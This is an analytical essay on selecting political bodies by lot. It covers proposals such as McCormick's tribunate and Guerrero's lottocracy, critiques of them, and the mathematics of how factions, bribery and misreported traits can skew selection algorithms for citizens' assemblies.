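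The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule adds in *Power to the People* that tribunes would serve for one year and that McCormick also excludes career officeholders. According to another review, *McCormick, Machiavellian Democracy*, the next year's tribunes could indict their predecessors by a two-thirds vote. Tribunes would therefore have something to fear after leaving office, which Landa and Pevnick thought legislators chosen by lot would lack.

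The tribunes would have a far broader task than Bagg's jurors, because they could pick any of the year's laws to block. Vermeule expects wealthy interests to influence the experts who explain those laws to them. McCormick wants experts who are as non-partisan as possible, but Vermeule answers that both parties may share the biases of the elite. He also points out that Congress could get around a single veto by passing two bad laws, since one would survive. Similarly, an industry that feared a veto would only need to interest the tribunes in somebody else's law. The Equality by Lot reviewer adds that lobbyists could easily target 51 people and hide payments to them in offshore bank accounts.

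McCormick would exclude the wealthy because they might vote in their own interest, and also because counting them among "the people" lets them "dominate common citizens in quasi-anonymous and largely uncontested ways" (quoted in Vergara 2022, *Republican Constitutionalism*). In Rome, everyone knew which offices belonged to the plebeians, whereas today the law treats a billionaire and a cleaner as the same kind of citizen. McCormick thinks this hides the conflict between them. In *Greater, more honorable and more useful to the republic*, he says he aims to stop economic inequality from turning into political inequality.

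The legal scholar Ganesh Sitaraman discusses a similar body in a 2017 book. *Ganesh Sitaraman's sortition version of the Roman tribunes* (2017) quotes the economist Angus Deaton's description of it, in which the 51 citizens come from the bottom 90% by income. A limit based on income can exclude very different people from one based on wealth. The heir to a large fortune might report little income one year and enter the draw, while a surgeon still paying off her student loans could be excluded.

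### Tax juries open to everyone

Arlen would also use randomly chosen citizens to check the power of the rich, but he wouldn't exclude the rich from the draw. He is concerned with legal tax avoidance, which courts can't punish. He cites the economist Gabriel Zucman's estimate that about 8% of the world's household financial wealth, or $7.6 trillion, was in offshore tax havens in 2014, though not all of it was there to avoid tax. Companies shift profits too. By 2011, Apple was routing 64% of its worldwide pre-tax profits to a holding company in Ireland, where it made 1% of its sales.

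Arlen argues that tax avoidance and political power reinforce each other. Very rich people can afford advisers who reduce their taxes, and they can spend the savings on lobbying to keep the loopholes open. A legislature under that pressure may not close them by itself.

He proposes two citizen tax juries of about 50 people each, one for very wealthy individuals and one for multinational companies. Paid members would serve for four years, meeting two days a week for eleven months a year. The juries would examine roughly ten people and ten companies a year. They could demand financial records and question their targets in public. An executive might have to explain why a company that depends on American roads pays so little American tax.

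Each jury could send the legislature one recommendation a year. Legislators would have 60 days to schedule a debate and six months to publish a response. Every two years the jury could also put one reform to a referendum, so legislators couldn't just ignore its ideas. Arlen also suggests an optional public register of the worst tax avoiders, who would face annual hearings and tax audits.

Some of these people would have broken no law, so punishing them might seem unfair. Arlen replies that legislators would announce, when they created the juries, that all tax arrangements from then on were open to review. Anyone who used a loophole afterwards would know the risk. This deals with the objection to retrospective punishment, but taxpayers still couldn't know in advance which legal arrangements a jury would condemn.

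Bagg mentions tax juries approvingly as a broader kind of oversight, yet they would have several of the features that worry him about legislatures. Members would serve for years, set much of their own agenda and learn a technical subject from permanent staff, who would also help choose the targets. A company hoping to escape attention could try to influence the staff, and if it succeeded, the public would see only that the jury had examined ten other companies. Arlen proposes regular turnover and a temporary ban on members taking certain lobbying or consulting jobs after they serve. He argues that even a partly effective jury would be an improvement, since nobody currently holds legal tax avoiders to account.

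### Can equal citizens be too rich to serve?

Many states once barred poor men from voting or holding office, and most people now regard those rules as unjust. McCormick's tribunate would exclude the rich instead. *Why don't philosophers propose institutional reforms?* objects that setting "the people" against the wealthiest conflicts with widely shared liberal principles of individual freedom. It suggests keeping the rich in the draw and limiting the tribunes to calling referendums to repeal laws. All the tribunes would lose office if three of these referendums failed.

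It is also hard to decide who counts as rich. The Equality by Lot reviewer notes that McCormick's book uses both the top 10% and the top 20%, whereas birth and law decided who was a Roman patrician. A commenter replied that colours exist even though nobody can say exactly where green becomes blue. That seems a fair answer, since democracies also set a somewhat arbitrary voting age, and a cutoff like this is acceptable if the rule has a good enough purpose.

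Defenders of the tribunate can say that wealthy citizens already have more influence than others, through donations, lobbyists and elections that favour them. A billionaire barred from serving as a tribune would still have far more influence than a bus driver who was eligible. Vermeule describes the tribunate as a kind of class-based affirmative action. Rawls's standard gives the defenders' argument some support, because it covers the chance to influence policy as well as the chance to hold office.

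But that defence applies only to the very rich. The wealthiest tenth of American households includes many doctors, managers and retired people with valuable homes, who have far less access to politicians than billionaires do. They would lose a chance to hold office to make up for a power that most of them don't have.

The exclusion would also do little to change who wins votes. If the lottery drew 51 tribunes from the whole adult population, an average of about five would come from the wealthiest tenth, and the chance of their forming a majority would be less than one in a trillion. Five confident, well-educated people might still sway the other 46 in discussion. But excluding them wouldn't necessarily keep out everyone with close ties to wealth, such as a billionaire's employees or his adult daughter, if she lives modestly in her own household.

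In *The Tribunate as a Realist Democratic Innovation*, Prinz and Westphal (2023) want a tribunate with no test of wealth or education for members. They believe that powerful elites no longer correspond neatly to economic classes, and that selecting members by class would focus the tribunate too narrowly on one kind of conflict. They would draw tribunes from the entire population but still have them speak for people without power.

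Bagg's juries could deal with conflicts of interest case by case. Courts already excuse jurors who have money at stake in a trial, and they could likewise excuse anyone who owned shares in the shipbuilder, whether a millionaire or a welder with a small pension. That person could still serve on other juries. The tribunate couldn't easily do the same, because its members might choose any law and nobody would know beforehand which of them stood to gain.

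Excusing individuals wouldn't satisfy McCormick, who wants common citizens as a class to have their own office. Vergara reports that in 2018 he went much further and proposed popular trials for political corruption in which wealthy citizens and public officials could face the death penalty, while the poor would be exempt. Excluding the wealthy from a lottery is far milder, but it also makes a citizen's legal position depend on wealth. A rule based on financial interests in a particular case avoids this and still keeps a company's owners from judging its contract.

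## Whether an equal chance of selection is political equality

McCormick would bar rich people from his lottery because he thinks treating everyone alike conceals the power of wealth. Guerrero would give every adult the same chance of being selected, and argues that this treats citizens as equals at least as well as elections do. If he is right, people could give up the vote without losing anything equality requires. Whether he is right depends on what citizens should have equal amounts of.

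### Office, selection and policy

According to Boston Review, Guerrero compares three kinds of equality citizens might have: an equal chance of holding office, equal influence over who holds it, and equal influence over policy.

Lotteries equalise the chance of holding office much better than elections do, because selection by lot does not depend on a person's degrees or savings. Any adult may stand for election, but some have far better prospects than others. Jakobi (2019), in *The Egalitarian Quality of Lottocracy*, reports that 91% of the members of a recent German parliament had been to university, compared with less than 15% of the population. Constituency candidates for the two largest parties spent, on average, between €6,600 and €10,500 of their own money on their campaigns.

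Influence over who holds office is harder to compare. Each voter has one vote, but a newspaper owner may also sway thousands of other people's votes. Jakobi uses the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between impact, which is the difference a person makes by her own vote, and influence, which also includes the difference she makes by persuading, paying or frightening others into voting as she does. Elections equalise impact but not influence. Guerrero claims that a lottery equalises influence over selection too, because nobody can influence who is chosen.

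Guerrero is right, but people can be equal because they are equally powerless. As Jakobi points out, this is true of everyone in a dictatorship except the dictator. Guerrero's proposal is a good protection against the political power of wealth, but it doesn't give citizens any power to share.

Guerrero considers the two systems tied on influence over policy, since representatives have far more power than other people in both. Boston Review replies that voters influence policy when they choose who governs. It quotes Guerrero's own account of how policy on matters from abortion to the minimum wage can change when control of a legislature changes hands: "In the next moment, nearly everything is reversed." In his lottocracy, about 99.997% of citizens would have no such direct influence at any given time.

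They could still protest, write and petition. But if voters know as little as Guerrero thinks, the members of his legislatures would have little reason to follow public opinion. A farmer could usefully tell the water legislature that her well had run dry, but her view of what the law should be would carry little weight. Equality by Lot's *A predictable critique of Guerrero's Lottocracy* (2025) names the philosopher Niko Kolodny as the essay's author. It defends sortition but accepts that he makes effective use of Guerrero's low opinion of the public.

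### One chance in 1,440

Guerrero's lottery would fill 3,000 places a year. The United States has about 260 million adults, so each would have roughly one chance in 87,000 of selection in any year. For someone who stays eligible for 60 years, the chance of serving at least once is

1 − (1 − 3,000/260,000,000)^60 ≈ 0.0007,

or about 0.07%. That is one chance in 1,440. Of 10,000 people who turned eighteen in the same year, about seven would ever serve. If the state could share out the time in office evenly instead of drawing lots for it, each adult would get about 18 hours in a lifetime.

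GLOBALCIT's *Representing European citizens* describes the chances of being selected by lot as "tiny but equal", in reply to people who dismiss them as equal but tiny. Most Europeans, especially young people, believe they have no chance of winning an election, so even a very small chance of selection might seem an improvement.

A single vote also carries very little power. Jakobi calculates that Germany had 61.5 million eligible voters and 709 members of parliament, or about 86,700 voters for each member. An American's yearly chance of selection in Guerrero's lottery also happens to be about one in 86,700. Any equal share of power in a large country is very small. Elections give each voter such a share, while a lottery gives everyone an equal chance of being one of the few who get a large one. Jakobi prefers the lottery because she thinks the power of a single vote is mainly symbolic.

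Her calculation treats each vote as though the voter cast it alone. Two million pensioners who object to a pension cut can vote against the government together, and the government knows it. They couldn't combine their chances of selection in the same way. If each had one chance in 87,000, some would probably win seats, but the rest could only hope that those members agreed with them.

Shorter terms and more panels would raise the chance of serving. According to Jakobi, almost every citizen of ancient Athens held office at least once, although only some of the men were citizens. To give every American adult one turn in 60 years, a lottery would have to fill about 4.3 million places a year. Threlkeld's juries of 1,000 people would come closer to this than Guerrero's legislatures. With 500 of these juries a year, an adult would have about an 11% chance of serving at least once in 60 years, but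 each juror would have a say on only one law.

### What people would lose with the vote

In their 2024 book *The Lottocratic Mentality*, Lafont and Urbinati argue that having the same chance of ruling one another does not make citizens political equals. Pénigaud de Mourgues's review of the book, *The Oasis and the Mirage*, quotes them as saying that a lottery equalises the probability of getting to "exercise unilateral power over others". In an election, by contrast, all citizens take part in the same decision about which parties and programmes will govern them.

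Lottocrats often answer that the members will resemble the public and will have had time to learn, so they should reach the decision the public would have reached if everyone had studied the question. Lafont and Urbinati object that this assumes people alike in age, sex or occupation will also think alike. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont compares the idea of the "citizen-representative" with the populist belief that a leader can embody the people.

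The time that members spend learning also separates them from everyone else. Suppose the members of a transport legislature at first oppose charging drivers for using busy roads, but change their minds after months of evidence and introduce a charge. A driver who heard none of this evidence has to pay without having been persuaded, and she can't vote the members out. Lafont and Urbinati think people who hold power owe others reasons they could accept. They fear that members who believe they already speak for the people won't feel any need to give such reasons.

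Pénigaud de Mourgues thinks this is unfair to lottocrats, because an unelected assembly would depend on public consent and so would probably have to explain itself. His own observations of two French citizens' conventions are less reassuring. On a questionnaire about whom they represented, the vast majority of the climate convention's members answered "myself" or "those who are like me". Members of both conventions started out modest about their role but soon came to believe that their competence entitled them to influence. The climate convention's members ended up trusting the general public even less than they trusted the government. These members knew they were only advising, and nobody knows whether people with the power to make laws would feel more or less responsible to the public.

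Another defence of lotteries is that the vote is already worth little, because money shapes what voters can choose. The Nation (2026) quotes Landemore's claim that policy responds more to rich voters even in Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. If she is right, American campaign spending can't be the only cause of the problem, and abolishing election campaigns may not solve it.

People may still have reason to keep a vote that is worth less than it should be. A landlord who makes large donations may have far more influence on housing policy than his tenant, but politicians still need tenants' votes. In a lottocracy, lawmakers would not need anything from the tenant. Defenders of lotteries therefore have to show that she would gain more from lawmakers who owed nothing to her landlord than she would lose by giving up her vote.

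Lafont and Urbinati would keep the vote and use minipublics to help voters. Under their preferred proposal, citizens could put forward measures, a minipublic would select and amend them, and the whole public would vote on the result. Everyone would then share in the final decision. But wealthy interests could pay for a campaign before the vote, as technology companies did for the Californian ballot initiative Bagg describes.

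### Are elected politicians anyone's equals?

Shoemaker (2024), in *Democratic Equality and the Elected Avatars of the People*, argues that elections themselves make some citizens superior to others. In a democracy, as he defines it, no citizen is the political superior of any other, and the public as a whole is superior to each of them. He includes the second condition because equality alone isn't enough. Deciding every question by coin toss would treat everyone equally, but only because nobody would control the result.

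He gives the example of Tom Reed, a Republican congressman from New York who was trying to repeal the Affordable Care Act, a health insurance law, in 2017. Angry constituents confronted Reed at a public meeting, and he told them he acted for the district as a whole. One replied that, according to a poll, only 17% of Reed's constituents agreed with him about repeal. Reed said he was acting for their good, even if it wasn't what they wanted.

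Shoemaker thinks the trouble lies in Reed's position more than in his manners. Because Reed represents hundreds of thousands of people, his opinions matter far more than any one of theirs. Journalists court him, lobbyists give him presents, and donors pay to sit near him at dinner. A lawyer also has power over a client's affairs, but he isn't her superior, because she can instruct or dismiss him. A single constituent has no such control over a representative. Only the constituency as a whole can replace him, and it has to wait for an election. Shoemaker concedes that the problem is less severe where people vote for party lists, although such countries still have a head of government who represents everyone.

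He argues that in a legislature chosen by lot, the whole body would represent the public, while each member would speak only for herself. He compares this with a housing co-operative of 400 people who look after a garden. Every week they draw lots to decide who will do the work, leaving out anyone who has had a turn until everyone has had one. Some people have more to do than others in a given week, but they are all still equal partners.

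The comparison works because everyone in the co-operative eventually has a turn. If Guerrero's lottery followed the same rule, giving every current American adult a turn would take almost 87,000 years. Shoemaker himself says that choosing an emperor by lot to rule for life wouldn't be democratic. Boston Review raises the similar possibility of a lottery that picks people at eighteen to be legislators until they die. Everyone would have had the same chance, but a small group would still rule everyone else. Equal chances make people equal partners only if the members change often and a fair number of people have a realistic prospect of serving.

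Shoemaker prefers panels that consider one issue, vote once and disband, and he suggests keeping their discussions secret until then. He expects people to flatter the members no more than they flatter jurors. This is plausible for people who serve on a panel for a few weeks. It is less plausible for someone who spends three years in Guerrero's energy legislature, because Landa and Pevnick expect lobbyists to court her with the prospect of a job. Shoemaker's argument therefore supports many short-lived panels better than it supports a lottocracy like Guerrero's.

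### Someone like you

People whom the lottery never picks might still benefit from it. Zakaras quotes the political scientist Robert Putnam, who called it "the most obvious hypothesis" that decision makers favour the social groups they come from. A legislature with more cleaners and fewer lawyers might therefore make better laws for cleaners, including the many who never serve. Jakobi suggests that a demographically typical parliament would reflect an unselected citizen's attitudes better than an elected one whose members came mostly from one social class.

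Brennan and Freiman think this reassurance is morally wrong. In their view, lottocrats would disenfranchise nearly everyone and then tell people not to worry, because somebody demographically like them will hold power. This treats individuals as tokens of their groups, which Brennan and Freiman say would be wrong even if demographic facts predicted political opinions very well. For example, a retired miner might have come to support closing the remaining coal mines. If the state takes away his vote and points out that the energy legislature includes two other retired miners, he hasn't had a say, even if both happen to agree with him.

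Elected politicians make similar claims when they choose candidates to appeal to a particular group, but the miner can vote against those candidates. The objection is weaker against arguments for sortition that don't rely on resemblance, such as Bagg's. Shoemaker says that each member represents only herself, but he still expects the members as a group to be a representative sample of the public, and the miner might wonder why a representative sample should satisfy him.

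### Who can afford to say yes

The numbers so far apply only if everyone who wins a place takes it. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) lists low acceptance rates among the main obstacles to representative panels. Suppose that a lottery gives people with private incomes and people who care for a sick relative the same chance of being offered a place. If eight in ten of the first group accept but only two in ten of the carers do, someone with a private income is four times as likely to serve.

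Guerrero would reduce this gap by paying members well, covering the cost of moving and protecting their jobs. Those measures would help an employee in a large firm more than a café owner whose customers go elsewhere while she is away for three years. Guerrero says that members will go home to the same concerns as before, such as keeping a small business open or helping a brother who has just left prison. Boston Review asks how they could attend to those concerns from the other side of the country. The brother needs help while his sister is away, and a higher salary wouldn't let her give it in person.

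Rawls's standard helps to separate the acceptable refusals from the others, because it requires roughly equal chances only for people who are similarly able and motivated. Someone who turns down a place because she would hate three years of lectures on hydrology is less motivated, so her refusal doesn't count against the system. The café owner may be as keen to serve as anyone, and if she refuses because she can't afford the risk, her economic position has kept her out of office. A panel that met on a few weekends would be much easier for her to join.

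### Fair value, or one obstacle fewer

Scott bases his defence of lottocracy on Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own race, sex, wealth or talents. When they then design a constitution, they learn general facts about their society but still not their own place in it. Scott argues that they would reject elections, since any of them might belong to a minority that could never win office. A lottery would give a group that makes up 5% of the population about 5% of the seats over time. Its members could then argue their case in the legislature, even if they lost every vote.

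Scott also argues that Rawls's own principles limit electoral reform. A state can pay for campaigns, but powerful people get much of their influence from endorsements and media coverage, and Rawls doesn't allow restrictions on the content of political speech. A lottery stops that influence from deciding who takes office without restricting anyone's speech. This is the strongest part of Scott's case, because it would apply even in a country with excellent campaign finance laws.

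Critics can't answer Scott just by saying that elected politicians would govern more competently, because Rawls doesn't allow a society to trade away fair value for general benefits. Lafont and Urbinati's objection is harder to dismiss because the vote is itself a political liberty. They accept lotteries as a fair way to distribute something only when there isn't enough for everyone with a claim to it. Scott replies that public office is scarce in this way, and he seems right. The shortage of seats is a reason to fill them by lot, but it doesn't explain why everyone else should lose the vote, which isn't scarce.

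Scott tries to give citizens some of this power back by letting them rank topics for each legislature every year, approve new members before they take office, or vote to recall members who serve them badly. These votes would answer part of the objection, but they would also give wealthy interests something to campaign about. An oil company could pay for advertisements demanding the recall of a member who supported a carbon tax, and her colleagues would see the risk of supporting one. Scott warns that prejudiced voters could misuse approval votes in a divided society. Ranking topics seems safer, since no member's job would depend on the result, although an industry could still advertise to push regulation of itself down the list.

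A lottery comes close to securing the fair chance of holding office that Rawls wanted, especially if service is short enough for the café owner to accept. It doesn't secure a fair chance of influencing decisions. It removes campaign money as a cause of unequal influence but leaves other causes in place, and in a lottocracy, people who aren't selected lose the influence they had as voters.

Lafont and Urbinati say that replacing elections with sortition "would unfortunately be powerless" against political inequality that comes from economic power. They think only profound social and economic change would help. Pénigaud de Mourgues finds this too resigned, because states wrote the rules on property and companies and could rewrite them. After listening to the discussions in the French conventions, he concluded that such bodies threaten the interests of one class, the super-rich. He also says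 nobody yet knows whether lawmakers chosen by lot would resist lobbying better than elected ones.

The loss of the vote is an objection only to lottocracy. Bagg's oversight juries and Arlen's tax juries would leave elections in place, so a citizen who never served on one would keep all the votes she had before. She would have to accept some decisions by people she hadn't chosen, as she already does with trial juries. But she could vote for the legislators who set the juries' powers, and she wouldn't have to rely on a 1 in 1,440 chance of selection for her share of political influence.

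## What the mathematics of the draw guarantees

To control a panel, a wealthy interest needs a majority of members who will vote its way, whoever they are. In a pure lottery, where every adult has the same chance of being drawn and everyone drawn agrees to serve, a small group has almost no chance of getting that majority by luck. Organisers of real assemblies can't run a pure lottery, because most people decline.

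### Winning a majority by luck

Suppose that a faction makes up a share p of the population. Its members might work for one industry, or might have taken money from it. On a panel of 150, the faction needs 76 seats for a majority. Its chance of getting them is

P(at least 76 seats) = the sum, for j = 76 to 150, of C(150, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(150 − j),

where C(150, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of 150. Each term is the chance of winning exactly j seats. The same formula, with the numbers changed, gives the chance of a majority on smaller and larger panels.

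| Faction's share of the population | Panel of 15 | Panel of 150 | Panel of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 30% | 5% | 0.00001% | practically zero |
| 40% | 21% | 0.5% | practically zero |
| 45% | 35% | 9% | 0.07% |

A faction with a tenth of the population can expect 15 of the 150 seats, and its chance of winning the 76 needed for a majority is less than one in 10^35. Only a faction close to half the population has a realistic chance of a majority, and a larger panel reduces that chance. But a lottery does not protect against an interest that has persuaded most of the public. A faction with 55% of the population would win a majority of the 150 seats about 87% of the time.

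### Bribery before and after the draw

The same arithmetic applies to someone who pays bribes before the draw, because the people he has paid are a faction. To have even a 9% chance of a majority on a panel of 150 drawn from all American adults, he would have to pay 45% of them, or 117 million people. At $100 each, that would cost $11.7 billion, and at least one of the people he approached would surely tell a journalist. After the draw, he needs to bribe only 76 people, whose names he may know, and paying each of them $100,000 would cost $7.6 million.

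He may not need to buy that many. If 45% of the public already agrees with him, he can expect to start with 67 or 68 votes, so he has to buy only eight or nine more.

He could also make an offer before the draw and pay only afterwards. The trade group that Landa and Pevnick imagine does this through its reputation for giving former legislators good jobs. Everyone in the country can hear about the jobs, but the group only has to hire people who were drawn and voted the way it wanted, so the lottery doesn't make this any more expensive.

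A larger panel is harder to buy in secret. Suppose that each person the briber approaches has a 5% chance of reporting him. On a jury of 12 that decides by majority, he needs seven votes and has a 70% chance of buying them without anyone reporting him. On a panel of 150, he needs 76 votes and the chance falls to 2%. But if he already has the other votes and needs to buy only nine, the chance is still 63%, so size gives much less protection when opinion is evenly divided.

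Short service helps because a briber has only the time between learning the members' names and their vote. If he has a 1% chance each week of winning over any given member, he can expect to have won over three of the 150 after two weeks and about 119 after three years. The 1% rate is invented, but the advantage of a short term doesn't depend on its exact value.

If the organisers kept the names secret until the vote, a briber would know no more about whom to approach than he did before the draw. A member could still contact him and offer to sell her vote. A secret ballot makes that harder because she can't prove how she voted, but he could promise to pay her if the panel decides in his favour.

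### Most people decline

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that typically only 2% to 5% of people invited agree to take part. In the largest pool in the study, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats on an assembly recruited by the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation. At typical response rates, organisers would need to send between about 35,000 and 86,000 invitations to get a pool of that size.

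A faction therefore needs a large share of the volunteers, which can be much easier to get than a large share of the population. In the faction with 10% of the population, 30% of members might accept an invitation, perhaps because a trade association urges them to, while only 3% of other people do. Every 1,000 invitations would then produce 30 volunteers from the faction and 27 from everyone else. A simple draw of 150 people from a pool with these proportions would give the faction a majority about 70% of the time.

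The pool is also an easier target for bribes than the whole country. Someone who obtained the list of 1,727 volunteers could get a nearly even chance of a majority by paying about 860 of them, so organisers have good reason to keep the list secret. In countries such as Germany, where municipalities hold people's contact details, organisers can draw from only a limited number of cities. In *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, Gölz, Maly and colleagues developed algorithms that give everyone in the country the same chance of selection before the cities are drawn. But an advertiser could concentrate on the chosen cities once they became public.

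### Quotas and the reward for lying

Organisers use quotas to correct for differences in who volunteers. Suppose that 240 graduates and 60 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of 100, and the quotas require 50 of each. With k seats and n volunteers, an equal chance for everyone would be k/n, here 100/300, or 33%. The quotas make equal chances impossible, because each graduate has a 50/240 (21%) chance and each non-graduate a 50/60 (83%) chance.

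A graduate who claims not to have a degree joins a group of 61 people, herself included, competing for 50 seats. This raises her chance of selection from 21% to 82%.

*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) considers three things a liar might want: a better chance of selection for herself, a worse chance for somebody else, or more seats for her group. If 40 of the graduates claimed to be non-graduates, all three would happen. The 50 non-graduate seats would be drawn from 100 people, so each liar would have a 50% chance of selection. An honest non-graduate's chance would fall from 83% to 50%. On average, the panel would contain 70 graduates and 30 non-graduates, while its records showed 50 of each.

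A company could exploit this by persuading 40 loyal graduates to volunteer. It could expect about eight of them to get seats if they told the truth, and 20 if they lied. Baharav and Flanigan relay anecdotes from assembly organizers about volunteers misreporting their traits, especially ones that are hard to verify. These volunteers mostly seem to act alone, but Baharav and Flanigan note that this might change if sortition became more politically mainstream.

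### Fair chances and honest answers

If education is the only trait with a quota, the most equal chances any method of drawing can give are 21% for graduates and 83% for non-graduates. With several traits, many panels may satisfy the quotas, and organisers use a selection algorithm to draw one of them.

Older algorithms filled the panel one person at a time, avoiding choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. Flanigan and colleagues found that one of these, called LEGACY, almost never picked certain people. In the pool of 1,727, equal chances would have been 6.4% each, but the volunteer least likely to be picked had a chance of at most 0.03%. The people it rarely picked tended to have several traits that were over-represented among the volunteers.

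Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, assigns probabilities to whole panels before it draws one. It makes the lowest chance of selection among the volunteers as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on. They proved that no other algorithm can do better by this measure. They tested LEXIMIN on ten assemblies in Europe and North America. It raised the lowest chance to 2.6% in the pool of 1,727, and across all ten the lowest chance was between 26% and 65% of k/n.

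However, LEXIMIN does not limit how high a person's chance of selection can be. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) showed that this widely used algorithm is highly manipulable, and confirmed its theoretical results on eight real datasets.

An example adapted from Baharav and Flanigan shows why. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for a panel of 20. Half the members must be graduates, and half must live in towns. The pool has 250 urban graduates, 250 rural non-graduates, 499 rural graduates and one urban non-graduate. The panel can meet both quotas only if it has as many urban non-graduates as rural graduates. The 499 rural graduates can therefore have at most one seat between them, and only if the urban non-graduate also gets a seat.

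LEXIMIN gives the rural graduates the best chance it can by selecting the urban non-graduate every time. If a rural graduate pretends to be a second urban non-graduate, LEXIMIN will always select him too. An alternative called Minimax makes the highest chance anyone has of being selected as low as possible. This leaves little to gain by lying, but gives the rural graduates almost no chance.

Baharav and Flanigan's algorithm, Goldilocks, avoids both extremes. It chooses everyone's chances so as to minimise

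(highest chance) ÷ (k/n) + (k/n) ÷ (lowest chance).

The first part is large when somebody's chance is far above k/n, and the second is large when somebody's chance is far below it. Applying the three rules to the pool of 1,000 gives these results:

| Algorithm | Chance of each rural graduate | Chance of the urban non-graduate | Chance of a rural graduate who lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEXIMIN | 0.2% | 100% | 100% |
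| Goldilocks | 0.09% | 45% | 32% |
| Minimax | 0.008% | 4% | 4% |

Goldilocks makes lying much less rewarding than LEXIMIN does, but it also roughly halves the small chance that an honest rural graduate has.

Baharav and Flanigan also proved that if c of the n volunteers lie, the most that any of them can gain is roughly proportional to (√c)/n under Goldilocks, but can be proportional to c/n under LEXIMIN. So if a tenth of the volunteers lie, making the pool four times as large halves the limit under Goldilocks but may not help under LEXIMIN. This result assumes that every combination of traits in the pool is fairly common. If the quotas require a combination that only one volunteer has, every algorithm must select that person.

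Goldilocks did better on nine real pools than the proofs guarantee. In seven of them, the highest and lowest chances of selection it gave anyone were each within 10% of the best any algorithm could achieve for that chance alone.

Organisers can also let the public check the draw, which makes it harder for them to put their friends on the panel. They convert the probabilities into a list of 1,000 panels, publish it without names, and pick a three-digit number with lottery machines. A volunteer who appears on 210 of the panels knows she has a 21% chance of being chosen. Baharav and Flanigan found that this conversion hardly changed the chances that Goldilocks gave.

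Some selections are predictable even when nobody cheats. In four of the nine pools, the quotas gave at least one volunteer a 100% chance of selection. A briber who obtained the pool data and the quotas could identify any such volunteer and approach them before the draw.

### Equal chances can still favour a faction

Even if every volunteer has the same chance of being selected, a faction can have far too high a chance of winning a majority. Suppose organisers divide 1,500 volunteers into ten fixed panels of 150 and draw one panel. Each volunteer has a 10% chance of serving. If all 76 volunteers from one company are on the same panel, the company also has a 10% chance of a majority, though its employees make up only about 5% of the pool. If the organisers drew 150 volunteers individually instead, that chance would be practically zero.

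Nobody designed LEXIMIN or Goldilocks to create blocks like this. But *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) points out that the usual way of running them spreads the probability over only a few panels, which can make some people's selection depend heavily on other people's. Many different sets of panels can give volunteers the same individual chances, and details of the software determine which set it uses.

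The MAXENTROPY algorithm gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of being drawn. It counts the possible ways of completing a panel and uses those counts to draw one. Organisers could get the same equal chances by drawing panels at random until one met the quotas, but that would be far too slow.

De Azevedo and Gölz proved that MAXENTROPY resists manipulation as well as any algorithm can, under assumptions adapted from the 2024 work on lying. In the pool with one urban non-graduate, it would give her a 46% chance of selection and a rural graduate who lied a 38% chance, similar to their chances under Goldilocks. They tested it on 86 real lotteries, and it produced a panel for 78.

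MAXENTROPY's main drawback is that it is less fair to the unluckiest volunteers. In the 47 lotteries where de Azevedo and Gölz could compare the algorithms, the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer averaged 3.4% under MAXENTROPY and 8.0% under LEXIMIN. A slower version, FAIRMAXENTROPY, is designed to give each volunteer the same chance as LEXIMIN or Goldilocks would, while making the choice of panel as random as those chances permit. With LEXIMIN's chances as the target, it worked for 48 of the 86 lotteries.

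They also removed the quotas for one trait at a time, such as age, and checked how often the resulting panels would have met them anyway. MAXENTROPY was more likely to meet the missing quotas than LEXIMIN, which in many cases had no chance of doing so. Organisers who set no quota for wealth are likewise relying on chance to balance the panel by wealth.

De Azevedo and Gölz add, citing Peter Stone, that an unpredictable draw makes bribery harder, but only until the organisers announce the names.

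### Members who drop out

Some members drop out between the draw and the first meeting, which may be months apart. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) examined records from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found higher dropout rates among young people, racial minorities, people with the least education and people with less permanent housing. A panel that matches the public on the day of the draw may therefore be better off than the public by the time it meets.

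Organisers often keep alternates ready to replace people who leave. Assos and colleagues use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, simulate hundreds of possible sets of dropouts, and choose the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. They proved that fairly few simulations are enough, and tested the method on data from three American and four Canadian assemblies. In the American ones, half as many alternates as members worked as well as keeping the whole pool in reserve, provided that the estimated dropout rates were correct. When they used the actual dropouts, the results were less consistent, partly because some of the estimates were poor.

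This method does not choose alternates at random, and Assos and colleagues warn that a fixed route onto the panel could make manipulation significantly worse. It might also help a company remove a hostile member. The company could pay her to stay at home and, with enough information about the pool, predict who would replace her.

In *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) give an algorithm for choosing a panel that should remain representative after some members leave. It guards against the worst pattern of dropouts within set limits, including many similar people leaving together, while keeping every volunteer's chance of selection between a minimum and a maximum. They proved that it comes close to the best solution of a simplified problem that allows fractions of a person to be selected. They then limited the error from rounding those fractions to whole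 people, but on real data this step still made the panels noticeably less representative.

In tests of the algorithm on six Australian pools, removing the limits that kept people's chances of selection nearly equal reduced the worst breach of a quota, before rounding, by an amount equal to 30% to 80% of that quota's upper limit. Organisers who want a panel to remain representative after dropouts may therefore have to accept less equal chances.

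### What no algorithm can guarantee about wealth

Each of these algorithms starts with a list of volunteers. It can make their chances as equal as the quotas allow, but it can't give a chance to someone who declined because she couldn't spare the time.

Quotas for other traits correct this only in part. Suppose half of all non-graduates are financially secure, and 6% of that half volunteer, compared with 2% of the other half. Three-quarters of the non-graduate volunteers will then be financially secure. If the panel has 50 places for non-graduates, an even draw will give 37 or 38 of them to financially secure people, and the panel will still meet its education quota exactly.

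A quota for wealth would correct that imbalance if everyone reported their wealth truthfully. But poorer people would probably be scarce among the volunteers, so a rich person could improve his chance of selection by claiming to be poorer than he is. Organisers would struggle to catch him without seeing his bank or tax records. Assos and colleagues say that no method can guarantee that volunteers have nothing to gain by lying, even when nobody drops out.

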